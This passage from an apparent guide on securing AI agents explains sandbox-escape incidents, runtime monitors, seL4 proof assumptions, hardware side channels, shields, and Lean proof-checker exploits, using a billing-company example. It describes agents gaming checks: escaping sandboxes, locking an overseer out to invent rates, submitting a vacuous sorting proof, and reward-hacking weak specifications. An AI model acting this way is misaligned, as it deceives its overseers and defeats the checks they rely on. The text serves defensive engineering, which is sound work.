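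Finally, the company has to plan for the sandbox to fail. OpenAI now puts network controls both at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, and is designing them so that a compromised workload or service cannot change its own limits. The billing company can do the same on a smaller scale by keeping payment credentials off the machine that hosts the sandbox and having a separate firewall block connections to every address except the model's. An agent that escaped from the virtual machine still could not pay anyone with those credentials.

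In the summer's incidents, noticing the problem took much longer than stopping it. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Anthropic did not find its earliest cases, from April, until late July. A monitor should therefore watch the agent while it runs and be able to stop it without waiting for a person. Anthropic has built one that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts someone.

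OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. However, OpenAI had used that incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that a monitor will catch a different incident. The billing company should therefore also rehearse a shutdown in which the monitor has missed everything and the first warning comes from a customer.

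## Reading the assumptions of a formal proof

When testers fail to break out of a sandbox, they show only that they didn't find a way out. A machine-checked proof supports a stronger claim, because it also covers attempts nobody has made. An engineer writes a *model*, a mathematical description of how the system can behave, and states a property. A program then checks every step of an argument that the property holds for every behaviour the model allows.

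The proof can cover those behaviours without listing them. For example, the billing company has a daily cap of $20,000 per supplier. In the model, the day's total for a supplier starts at zero and can rise only through a payment that keeps it at or below $20,000. The total therefore stays within the cap after any number of payments in any order. This holds however the agent chooses its payments, even if it has studied every past refusal.

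Within its model, a correct proof is the strongest guarantee against an adaptive agent, because the agent can't violate it however long it searches. If the agent does succeed, it has used something the model omits. This model omits the refund tool, so any money the agent sends through that tool doesn't contradict the proof.

### What the seL4 theorems say

The best-known proof of this kind is about seL4, one of the few kernels with machine-checked proofs. seL4 is a *microkernel*: it provides only basic mechanisms, such as separate memory, message passing and access control, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. The billing company could run the agent's whole Linux system in a virtual machine on seL4, with the payment program in a separate compartment.

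The central theorem, *functional correctness*, is that the kernel's C code does only what a formal specification allows. This rules out common flaws such as writing past the end of a memory buffer. On some processors, a further proof covers the compiled machine code, so the company does not have to trust the compiler.

A program can follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification has a gap. Klein, Andronick and colleagues note in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that functional correctness alone does not rule out clever, unexpected uses of the kernel that get around its protections. The seL4 proofs therefore include separate security theorems for *integrity*, which means that a program cannot change data without the authority to write to it, and *confidentiality*, which means that it cannot learn information without the authority to read it.

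Confidentiality needs a definition that covers inference as well as direct reading. Suppose the payment program holds a secret key. Imagine running the system twice, with keys *k*₁ and *k*₂, while the agent follows the same strategy *S*. Roughly, the theorem states that for every strategy and every pair of keys,

what the agent observes under (*S*, *k*₁) = what the agent observes under (*S*, *k*₂).

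If the agent observes the same things whichever key the program holds, it cannot learn the key by choosing its next question cleverly. The theorem covers only observations that appear in the model.

The security theorems also depend on how the owner configures the system. Integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between scheduling *domains*, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor, but not between programs in the same domain. If an engineer gives the agent's virtual machine write access to the payment program's memory, the theorem is still true, but its guarantee no longer covers the payments.

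The theorems that apply depend on the processor and the configuration. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026. In June it had proved functional correctness for a configuration that supports tasks of different criticality, but so far only on RISC-V processors. Also in June, it removed a restriction that had made the confidentiality theorem hard to use. Developers previously had to fix each domain's share of processor time for as long as the system ran, but they can now load new schedules without stopping it.

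The record so far fits the theorems well. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since it finished that proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, even in configurations with proofs. Klein and colleagues also describe an attack exercise on an autonomous helicopter running seL4. The attackers started with full control of an onboard Linux virtual machine but could not break out of it, although the same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the test vehicles. The exercise does not prove security, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that the isolation works on a real machine.

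### What they assume

The project publishes its assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main ones are:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and the assembly code manages the processor's caches (small, fast memories) correctly.
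- No device overwrites the kernel's memory. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, so the programs that control them need proofs too.
- The model includes every channel through which information can flow. Only the confidentiality theorem needs this assumption, and the project states openly that it is false.

The page also describes a weaker part of the argument. To justify its assumptions about how the kernel itself uses memory, the team identified conditions that the kernel must meet and proved that it meets them. The proof checker cannot detect whether the team overlooked a condition.

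With the proof, reviewers don't have to check thousands of lines of code, but they still have to check that this short list of assumptions holds on the actual machine.

### Rowhammer and Spectre

Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain in *BP* that a proof is a deductive argument about a model, while "this computer is secure" is an empirical claim about a physical object. The proof therefore cannot establish that the computer matches the model. An attack on the computer shows that the two differ, but it doesn't refute the proof.

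When experts call a system "secure", they usually mean that it withstands attackers with specified powers, but other people tend to hear that it withstands all attacks. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Even experts need time to work out what a theorem guarantees. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported spending about a week on the main seL4 theorem before teaching it.

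Rowhammer broke an assumption that hardly anybody would have thought to write down, that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that repeatedly accessing one row of cells can change bits in neighbouring rows. The researchers caused such errors in 110 of the 129 modules they tested, in some cases with as few as 139,000 accesses, which take a program less than a hundredth of a second. Engineers had long treated changed bits as accidents, caused for example by cosmic rays, and measured how often they happened. Rowhammer let a program cause them deliberately, so the measured rate no longer limited the risk.

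Spectre exploits the guesses a processor makes while it waits for a test to finish. Suppose a program reads item *i* of a list only if *i* is less than the list's length. A modern processor may guess that the test will pass and read the item early. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed the cache, and another program can detect the change by timing its own memory accesses. Murray and van Oorschot point out that, in a model without guessing, one could prove that this code affects only the parts of the cache belonging to the list and a few variables. Adding guessing to the model would repair the proof for Spectre, but not for processor features that researchers have yet to discover.

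Some assumptions are hard to find because they follow from what a model leaves out. For example, Murray and van Oorschot examined a proof about isolation on Arm processors. Its model describes how instructions affect registers, memory and a few other parts of the processor, but it doesn't include time, so the proof implicitly assumes that an attacker has no clock. To discover this, a reader has to notice that time is missing from about 7,000 lines of formal definitions.

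### How far proofs about timing have got

seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover timing, which matters in practice because a program on seL4 can have a clock. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed ways for an operating system to prevent leaks through the timing of shared hardware. No one could yet prove that a realistic system had no timing channels, so the evidence had to come from measurements.

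Researchers have since worked on timing channels in both the operating system and the processor. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalised time protection in a way that can link to seL4's existing information-flow proofs. Linking it to the real kernel takes more work. One step is to show that the C code touches only the memory addresses that a simpler version of the kernel touches, and Liang was still addressing this in November 2025 in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. The seL4 project's assumptions still exclude timing channels.

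*fence.t.s* (2024) describes a processor instruction that an operating system can run whenever it switches between programs. To test it, the researchers had one program try to signal a secret to another through timing. On a fast processor core running an experimental version of seL4, the instruction removed every measured dependence on the secret. This is good evidence about the channels they tested, but it cannot rule out channels that nobody thought to measure.

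*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, July 2026) gives a proof that does cover unknown channels, for a small processor. The proof starts from a *leakage contract*, a list of the events that may affect timing, such as which memory addresses a program uses and which way it branches. The contract can, for example, allow a multiplier to finish early when one of the numbers is zero, as long as nothing else about the numbers affects the time. Lau and colleagues proved that if a program's listed events are the same for every secret, so is its timing, clock cycle by clock cycle. They combined this with an automatic check of a program for the Salsa20 cipher, so the final theorem covers the software and the processor together and the reader doesn't have to trust the contract.

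Their processor executes instructions speculatively and handles interrupts, but it has a minimal instruction set and runs one thread. The theorem excludes power consumption, physical access and timing differences within a clock cycle. No comparable proof exists for the server the billing company would rent. If the payment key is on the same machine as the agent, the company has to assume some timing channel exists. The safest fix is to keep the key on another machine.

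### Where verified systems have failed

Assumptions about software fail too. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs. Such systems keep data consistent across several computers, even when messages get lost. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs lay | Number |
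|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proven part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

None of the bugs found were in the protocols that the proofs covered, but they could crash servers, return wrong results or undermine the proofs' guarantees. One allowed a client to insert extra commands through the code that interpreted its requests. An agent's requests would pass through that code before reaching anything that had been proven.

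The study covered only three research systems, and the number of defects it found depends on where the researchers looked. Still, its results match the seL4 project's experience that defects appear at the limits of what a proof covers. An adaptive agent doesn't have to know where those limits are, because it will move towards them as its attempts elsewhere fail.

AI models have made proofs much easier to write, so buyers will see many more of them. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026), the proofs show only that programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, when they start from one of 239 entry points with an input under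 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. If the billing company used one of these libraries to read invoices, the proof would not rule out a wrong total.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The system's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a program checks. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. That is much less to read than the proof, but at 100 lines an hour it would still take a reviewer 260 hours.

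Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the proved properties and everything the proof relies on. A company deciding what an agent may do seems to need at least this much detail, because a proof that a program never crashes and a proof that it never reveals a key are useful against different actions.

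### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumption

Engineers often write separate proofs for the components of a large system. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, an engineer proves that a component guarantees *G* as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption *A*. Another proof then has to show that the surroundings do satisfy *A*. For example, one proof might show that the billing company's loader publishes only approved rates, assuming that only the accountant can use the signing key. A second proof would then have to show that the program storing the key prevents anyone else from using it.

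The component's specification has the form "if *A*, then *G*". In logic, such a statement is true whenever *A* is false. A controller that can make *A* false can therefore meet the specification without delivering *G*.

Suppose *A* is "the accountant eventually answers every query" and *G* is "the agent eventually bills every order at a rate the accountant confirmed". The agent also manages the mailbox that holds the queries. It could do its job in two ways:

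| What the agent does | *A* | *G* | "If *A*, then *G*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends each query and waits for the answer | True | True | True |
| Locks the accountant out of the mailbox and invents the rates | False | False | True |

This problem arose in *reactive synthesis*, in which software constructs a controller from a specification. In *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck observe that synthesis tools often produce controllers that prevent an assumption from holding. They add a requirement that the controller must always leave its environment able to satisfy the assumption. In any environment that satisfies *A* on its own, the resulting controller ensures that both *A* and *G* hold. For the widely used class of specifications they study, the extra requirement does not increase the asymptotic computing time.

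*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2007) covers the case where two components both still have to be built. Together they must achieve both components' goals. Each must also achieve its own goal when its partner is replaced by any other component that achieves the partner's goal.

These methods help with controllers that software builds from a specification. An AI agent is not built this way, so the company has to protect the assumption differently. It can remove the agent's access to the mailbox, and it can also split *G* into two parts. "No invoice goes out at an unconfirmed rate" does not depend on the accountant, so a gate can enforce it unconditionally. Only "every order eventually gets an invoice" has to depend on the accountant's answers. If the agent locks the accountant out after this split, invoices will stop and somebody will notice.

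### Guarantees that cover any controller

Some designs assume nothing about the controller's behaviour. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex, unverified controller normally runs the system. A simple, well-understood controller stands by, and a switch transfers control to it while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls have a backup based on those of the older 747.

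Suppose an AI agent drives a cart in a warehouse, and the switch checks it every half-second. The cart is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can accelerate by at most 1 metre per second each second. Before the next check, it could cover 1.125 metres and reach 2.5 metres per second. If the simple controller can slow the cart by 2 metres per second each second, stopping takes another 2.5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 1.56 metres. If the wall is more than about 2.7 metres away, the switch can therefore leave the agent in charge until the next check, because the simple controller could still stop the cart in time even if the agent accelerated straight at the wall.

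That guarantee depends on the brakes. On a wet floor where they work half as well, a cart 2.7 metres from the wall could hit it at about 1.8 metres per second. If the agent also decides how much the cart carries, it can weaken the braking by overloading the cart. The switch was supposed to work whatever the agent did, but its calculation included a number that the agent could change.

A *shield* applies a similar idea to individual actions. Suppose the billing company has $50,000 in its account, owes up to $30,000 in wages tomorrow and must never be overdrawn. The agent proposes to pay a supplier $25,000 today. A gate that checks only today's balance would allow the payment, and tomorrow's wages could then overdraw the account by $5,000. A shield would allow at most $20,000. This limit excludes customers' payments because nobody can guarantee they will arrive by tomorrow.

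To build a shield, software models a game between the agent and its environment. It starts with the set of forbidden states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment could force a violation whatever the agent does, until there are none left to add. The shield then blocks any action that could lead into the set. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that some shields offer the agent only safe actions, while others replace an unsafe choice. In both cases, the guarantee holds even if the agent is still learning and nobody can predict its behaviour.

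The shield needs a model of everything in the environment that affects safety. Calculating the shield in advance can take too long for large environments. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that looks only a few steps ahead while the agent runs, but it has no upper limit on its calculation time. The resulting delay is usually acceptable for a payment but not for a moving cart.

Könighofer and colleagues also discuss a method by Fulton and Platzer that monitors whether the environment still behaves as the safety proof assumed. If it does not, the learner may choose actions that the proof would have ruled out. Lifting the restriction is reasonable when the model is wrong by accident, since the backup strategy is then no longer proven safe. But it could be dangerous with an adaptive agent, because an agent that can disturb the environment may be able to release itself from the restriction.

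### Sorting the assumptions

For each assumption, the owner should ask whether the agent could make it false, or exploit it if it is already false, including through the inputs it gives to other components. For example, the agent cannot add a bug to the kernel's assembly code, but it can choose system calls that trigger an existing one.

For a payment program that shares a machine with the billing agent on seL4, the result might be:

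| Assumption | Can the agent influence it? | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic rays rarely change memory | No | Use error-correcting memory and measured error rates |
| The boot code started the kernel correctly | No, unless the agent can alter the boot disk or its settings | Keep both outside the agent's reach |
| The assembly code handles every system call correctly | Yes, by choosing the calls | Review the code and test it with an opponent that searches |
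| Memory changes only when a program writes to it | Yes, through Rowhammer | Test the memory modules, or use a separate machine |
| No device overwrites the kernel | Yes, if the agent controls such a device | Keep device control outside the agent's virtual machine |
| Timing reveals no secrets | Yes, and it is known to be false | Keep the secrets on another machine |
| The processor has no other relevant effects missing from the model | Nobody has checked | Treat it as something the agent can influence |

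Accident statistics are good evidence only for assumptions that the agent cannot influence. Assumptions it can influence need a proof, a barrier, or a test by somebody who tries to make them fail. An unchecked assumption counts as one the agent can influence until there is evidence that it can't.

Unchecked assumptions are the hardest to list because nobody wrote them down. To find them, the owner can list everything the agent can use or observe, including clocks and devices, and look for each item in the proof's model. Anything missing points to an assumption. This requires someone who can read the model, so a company buying a verified product should ask the supplier for the comparison.

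The company should also date the classification, and redo it when researchers publish a new kind of attack, when it changes the hardware, or when it gives the agent a new permission. Before 2014, a careful engineer would probably have classified the assumption about memory as one that no program could influence.

The company's guarantee might then read: "In this verified configuration, no program in the agent's virtual machine can change the payment program's memory, as long as the assembly and boot code are correct, the hardware matches the model and no device the agent controls can write to memory directly. We tested the memory modules for Rowhammer in December 2026. The guarantee does not cover what the agent can learn from timing, so we keep the payment key on another machine."

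## Checking proofs that the agent wrote itself

The people who proved seL4 correct wanted a valid proof, but an AI agent may only be trying to get its proof accepted. Suppose the billing company asks its agent for a program that sorts suppliers' invoices by due date, with a proof that the program is correct, and installs the program if a proof checker accepts the proof. An agent that can't find a valid proof might still get its program installed by exploiting a flaw in the checker, or by proving something easier than what the company needed.

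The most popular checker for AI-written proofs is Lean, the *proof assistant* (a tool for writing and checking proofs) that Cedar's developers used. In November 2026, an AI-written Lean proof settled the Riemann hypothesis.

### From source text to kernel

A Lean file contains human-readable definitions, theorem statements and proofs. In a step called *elaboration*, Lean translates this text into complete expressions in a much smaller core language. It fills in details that the author left out and runs *tactics*, which are programs that construct parts of a proof. A small trusted component called the *kernel* (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) then checks the expressions.

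In the core language, a proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves. A proof of "if this invoice is overdue, the company owes interest" is a function *f* that takes any proof *a* that the invoice is overdue and returns *f a*, a proof that the company owes interest. The kernel works out the type of *f a* and compares it with the statement "the company owes interest". This check doesn't depend on how *f* or *a* was found, so a tactic can rely on guesswork or an AI model. If the tactic makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result.

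This works very well against honest mistakes. But tactics are programs, and according to the Lean manual, users can write them in Lean and use them immediately. So opening or building somebody else's proof runs that person's code, normally in the same process as the kernel. Hostile code could add a theorem that the kernel never checked, change what the symbols in a statement mean, or alter files on the computer. Henrik Böving, who works on a stricter checker, says everyday Lean "assumes its user is kind and well intended", which lets it skip many precautions and run faster.

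The manual's chapter on validating proofs separates *honest* attempts, where whoever writes the proof wants it to be valid but may make mistakes, from *malicious* ones, where the writer tries to mislead the user or exploit bugs. As a precaution, Lean's developers treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, though there is little sign so far that agents act this way. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean without being explicitly asked to. He helps develop Lean, so he would probably have heard of such a case, but a successful exploit might go unnoticed.

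### The manual's four levels of checking

The manual recommends stronger checks as the stakes rise. Each level includes the protection of the levels above it in this table:

| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs of the current theorem and honest bugs in tactics | The authors of imported libraries, and any axioms |
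| Listing the axioms | Catches gaps and invented axioms anywhere in the theorem's dependencies | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| Rechecking stored proofs with lean4checker | Catches bugs in Lean's bookkeeping and simple ways of adding unchecked theorems | That the stored files are well formed, and that nobody has changed the statement's meaning or compromised the computer |
| Comparator with additional kernels | Guards against actively malicious proofs and flaws in some of the kernels | The owner's statement, the sandbox, Comparator itself, Lean's logic, and that the kernels have no flaw in common |

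An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard ones, and any others in the list need an explanation. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026), for example, a nonsensical proof received the blue check marks in versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, but the list of axioms included one that didn't belong.

To use Comparator, the owner writes the theorem's statement in a separate *challenge* file and leaves the proof blank. Comparator builds the agent's solution in a sandbox, exports the result to a plain data format, and reads only the exported data. It then checks that the solution proves the same statement, that every definition in the statement is unchanged, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it runs the kernel on the exported proof. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the owner must also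 not have compiled the agent's file beforehand, because code in that file could have altered the challenge.

Comparator therefore needs a secure sandbox and a challenge file that the agent can't edit, because an agent that can edit the challenge can choose what it has to prove.

### Flaws in the checkers

On 4 January 2026, James Hanson posted a bogus proof, only a few lines long, of Fermat's Last Theorem, a true theorem whose genuine proof is enormous. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the bogus proof passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify, a community tool that compares a submitted proof with a reference statement. Its list of axioms also looked normal. The proof relied on a malformed object in the computer's memory that safe Lean code cannot create. SafeVerify loaded this object along with the stored proof, but Comparator's export turned it into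 an ordinary value, and the proof failed. SafeVerify's developer published a fix on 5 January.

In July, people found flaws in the kernel itself. Version 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). An attacker could exploit this flaw only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Kumar's proof exploited a missing check in the kernel's handling of certain complicated data types. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of *False*, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from *False*,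 so the flaw could have been used to "prove" anything. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. They released it the same day in version 4.32.2. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the flaw could be exploited even through Comparator.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found further mistakes. The release notes for version 4.33.0, published on 10 August (Lean, 2026), list five definite soundness flaws, including the two from July. Two of the five could affect people who used Comparator with the official kernel alone.

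These flaws don't put the year's major machine-checked theorems in doubt. A kernel flaw can let an invalid proof pass, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, and anyone can recheck the stored proof with a corrected kernel. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community used a new checker with its own correctness proof.

### How much a second kernel helps

Two flawed kernels are safe together if no false proof passes both. The false Collatz proof passed both the official kernel and *nanoda*, an independently written one. de Moura explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The proof placed an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted exactly where the official kernel failed to check. As with correlated failures in other software, a low rate of shared mistakes on ordinary proofs is weak evidence of safety against an opponent who can combine two mistakes in one proof.

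Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan reported the one in the official kernel, so the proof passed only an outdated version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Either way, an agent can learn from published bug reports which outdated checkers to target, and a second kernel is not much use unless it is up to date.

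Kernels with a common design can also have the same flaw. A third checker, *lean4lean*, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the official kernel's code.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, considers independent checking not worth the effort. He develops the rival proof assistant Isabelle, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares the stored proofs that such checkers need to a spare car that someone tows everywhere, only for it to break down too. He would rather keep complicated features out of the kernel, as systems such as HOL Light do, and notes that HOL Light has a verified version called Candle.

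Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of the additional kernel mistakes found with OpenAI's help. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they do not show that a second kernel has kept anyone from accepting a false theorem in practice. They are still good evidence that a second kernel makes the agent's search harder. Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel also stands, since the Collatz flaw was in one of the complicated features he would move out of the kernel.

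Lean's developers have since added more kernels and verified some of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command in version 4.35.0 that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of these, *con-leche*, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent if the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. Con-leche can check Lean's whole mathematics library of 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

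The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still contain a flaw. The developers therefore translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, *con-ron*, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now probably have to exploit compatible flaws in two different compilers or their supporting software. All the kernels still share the tool that exports the proof and the computer they run on, so a sixth kernel would not protect against a fault in either.

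Proof size also limits external checking. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method does not scale to the largest developments. An owner who accepts a proof too large to recheck is protected only by the weaker levels.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

No kernel can tell whether a theorem says what the company meant. Suppose the company's specification for the sorting program requires only that the output is in order. The agent could submit this Lean code, in which whole numbers stand for due dates:

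```
def sortDates (dates : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sortDates_ordered (dates : List Nat) :
    (sortDates dates).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that the dates in the output are in order, earliest first. An empty list has no dates to compare, so the statement is true and the one-word proof is valid. Every sound kernel should accept the proof, and if the company installs the program, all its invoices disappear from the payment queue.

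The company can repair the specification by also requiring that the output contain the same elements as the input. The wording needs care, as the possible results for the dates 3, 1, 3 show:

| Output | In order? | Same values as the input? | Same values, equally often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

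If the specification requires only that the output be in order and contain the same values, a program can still drop one of two invoices due on the same day. The requirement in the last column prevents this. For a list of numbers, each input then has only one possible output, and the company can ask for a Lean proof of that too. For whole invoices, two with the same due date can still appear in either order, so the company has to decide whether that order matters.

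Preconditions need the same care, since a theorem whose condition no list can meet holds for any program at all.

A specification can also be strong but cover too little. *log who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes a compression program with proofs about compressing and decompressing data. None of the proofs covered the code that reads a file's header, where a false size could crash the program.

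### How often specifications are too weak

Researchers have mostly measured how many specifications are defective, rather than how often agents knowingly exploit them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) asked language models to write verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The researchers inspected a random sample of the successful results and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. Nearly a quarter of the inspected successes were therefore valid proofs of defective specifications. When the specifications in Dafny were weak, the models gave trivial solutions.

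A model that writes both the proof and the specification can make the specification too easy to satisfy. *Re:Form* (2025) compared model-generated Dafny specifications with known correct ones. Of 115 failures that the researchers analysed, 60 involved a specification that was too weak and only four involved a trivial one. This suggests that a reviewer who looks only for obvious cheating would miss most of the specifications that are too weak. These figures are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the model failed.

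Training can teach a model to look for such gaps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for Dafny programs that passed verification learned compact ways to earn the reward, including returning constants when the specification allowed it. One task required only that the answer not be negative, so a program could pass by returning a fixed number.

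*SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for specifications that are always true or that exclude every input. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes could score higher than a serious attempt that fails. Existing training data also contains meaningless conditions. *ExVerus* (2026) found so many tasks with them in one dataset that it used a language model to judge each task five times, and kept only 67 tasks.

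The company can test its own specification before giving it to the agent. It writes several programs that are wrong in different ways, such as one that returns an empty list and one that drops duplicates, and checks that the specification rules out each of them. It should also check that the specification allows a few correct results, since a specification that is too strict may be impossible to meet.

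### When the statement is long

Some mistakes in a formal statement get noticed because they make it impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but doesn't account for Lean's natural numbers including zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous because the proof still passes Lean's check.

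Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so two numbers can have a difference of zero without being equal. The altered statement required only a difference of zero instead of equality, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks on Comparator's public website correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

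The primes 3 and 3 are easy to spot as a wrong answer for 20, but a reviewer has much more to read when a statement depends on a long chain of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in 2026, and Xena notes that the definitions that give the statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because if one of them described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The company's sorting specification has no comparable safeguard, because weakening it makes the proof easier.

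A reader also has to check that the Lean code states the same theorem as the accompanying paper. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and some of the code proves a substantial intermediate result.

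Even when a Lean proof and a written proof have the same statement, their arguments may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still proved, because Lean checks the argument in the Lean proof. But someone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

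Comparator can leave some definitions for the agent to fill in, which gives the agent another way to pass without solving the problem. Its documentation gives the example of deciding whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The agent has to supply an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. Instead of "true" or "false", the agent can supply the hypothesis itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a further check of every definition that the agent supplies.

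### A bet on 48 hours

In 2026, two specialists publicly bet $256 on whether such a failure would fool experts. One side wins if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result. The proof must pass Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining and discussing it, and the flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. Either a kernel exploit or a subtly wrong statement would count as a flaw.

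The specialist betting that this will happen has about eight years' experience with formal methods. He expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean, because software can score the results automatically, and points out that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. He also thinks models are improving fast enough for their exploits to get past a quick expert review. He did not know whether OpenAI's researchers had found all their kernel flaws deliberately or whether a model had come across some while cheating in training.

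His opponent, who writes and reviews Lean tactics and similar programs, agrees that more flaws will appear and some model will exploit one. But he doubts that experts would take two days to notice the exploit. An exploit has to use unusual features of Lean that are easy to search for, and an object that the kernel wrongly accepts often causes errors elsewhere. For example, when somebody rewrites the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source text, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Experts can also examine the exported proof without running any of the agent's code. He is most worried about a small exploit hidden in a huge proof, and admits that he paid less attention to wrong statements.

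His case is convincing for kernel exploits, particularly now that several verified kernels are available. It is weaker for wrong statements, because a valid proof of a weak theorem passes every technical test. If the bet succeeds, the more likely reason seems to be a mistaken definition somewhere in thousands of lines.

Neither outcome of the bet would settle the question for the billing company. The bet is about a proof so important that experts rush to examine it, while nobody outside the company will ever look at its sorting program, and the company may install it within minutes. The company should therefore write the specification itself, keep it where the agent can't edit it, and have somebody read every definition the specification uses. Comparator can then check the agent's proof with current versions of several kernels. If the definitions are too long for anyone to read, the company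 has to list their correctness as an assumption of its guarantee.

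## Testing a guarantee with an opponent that searches

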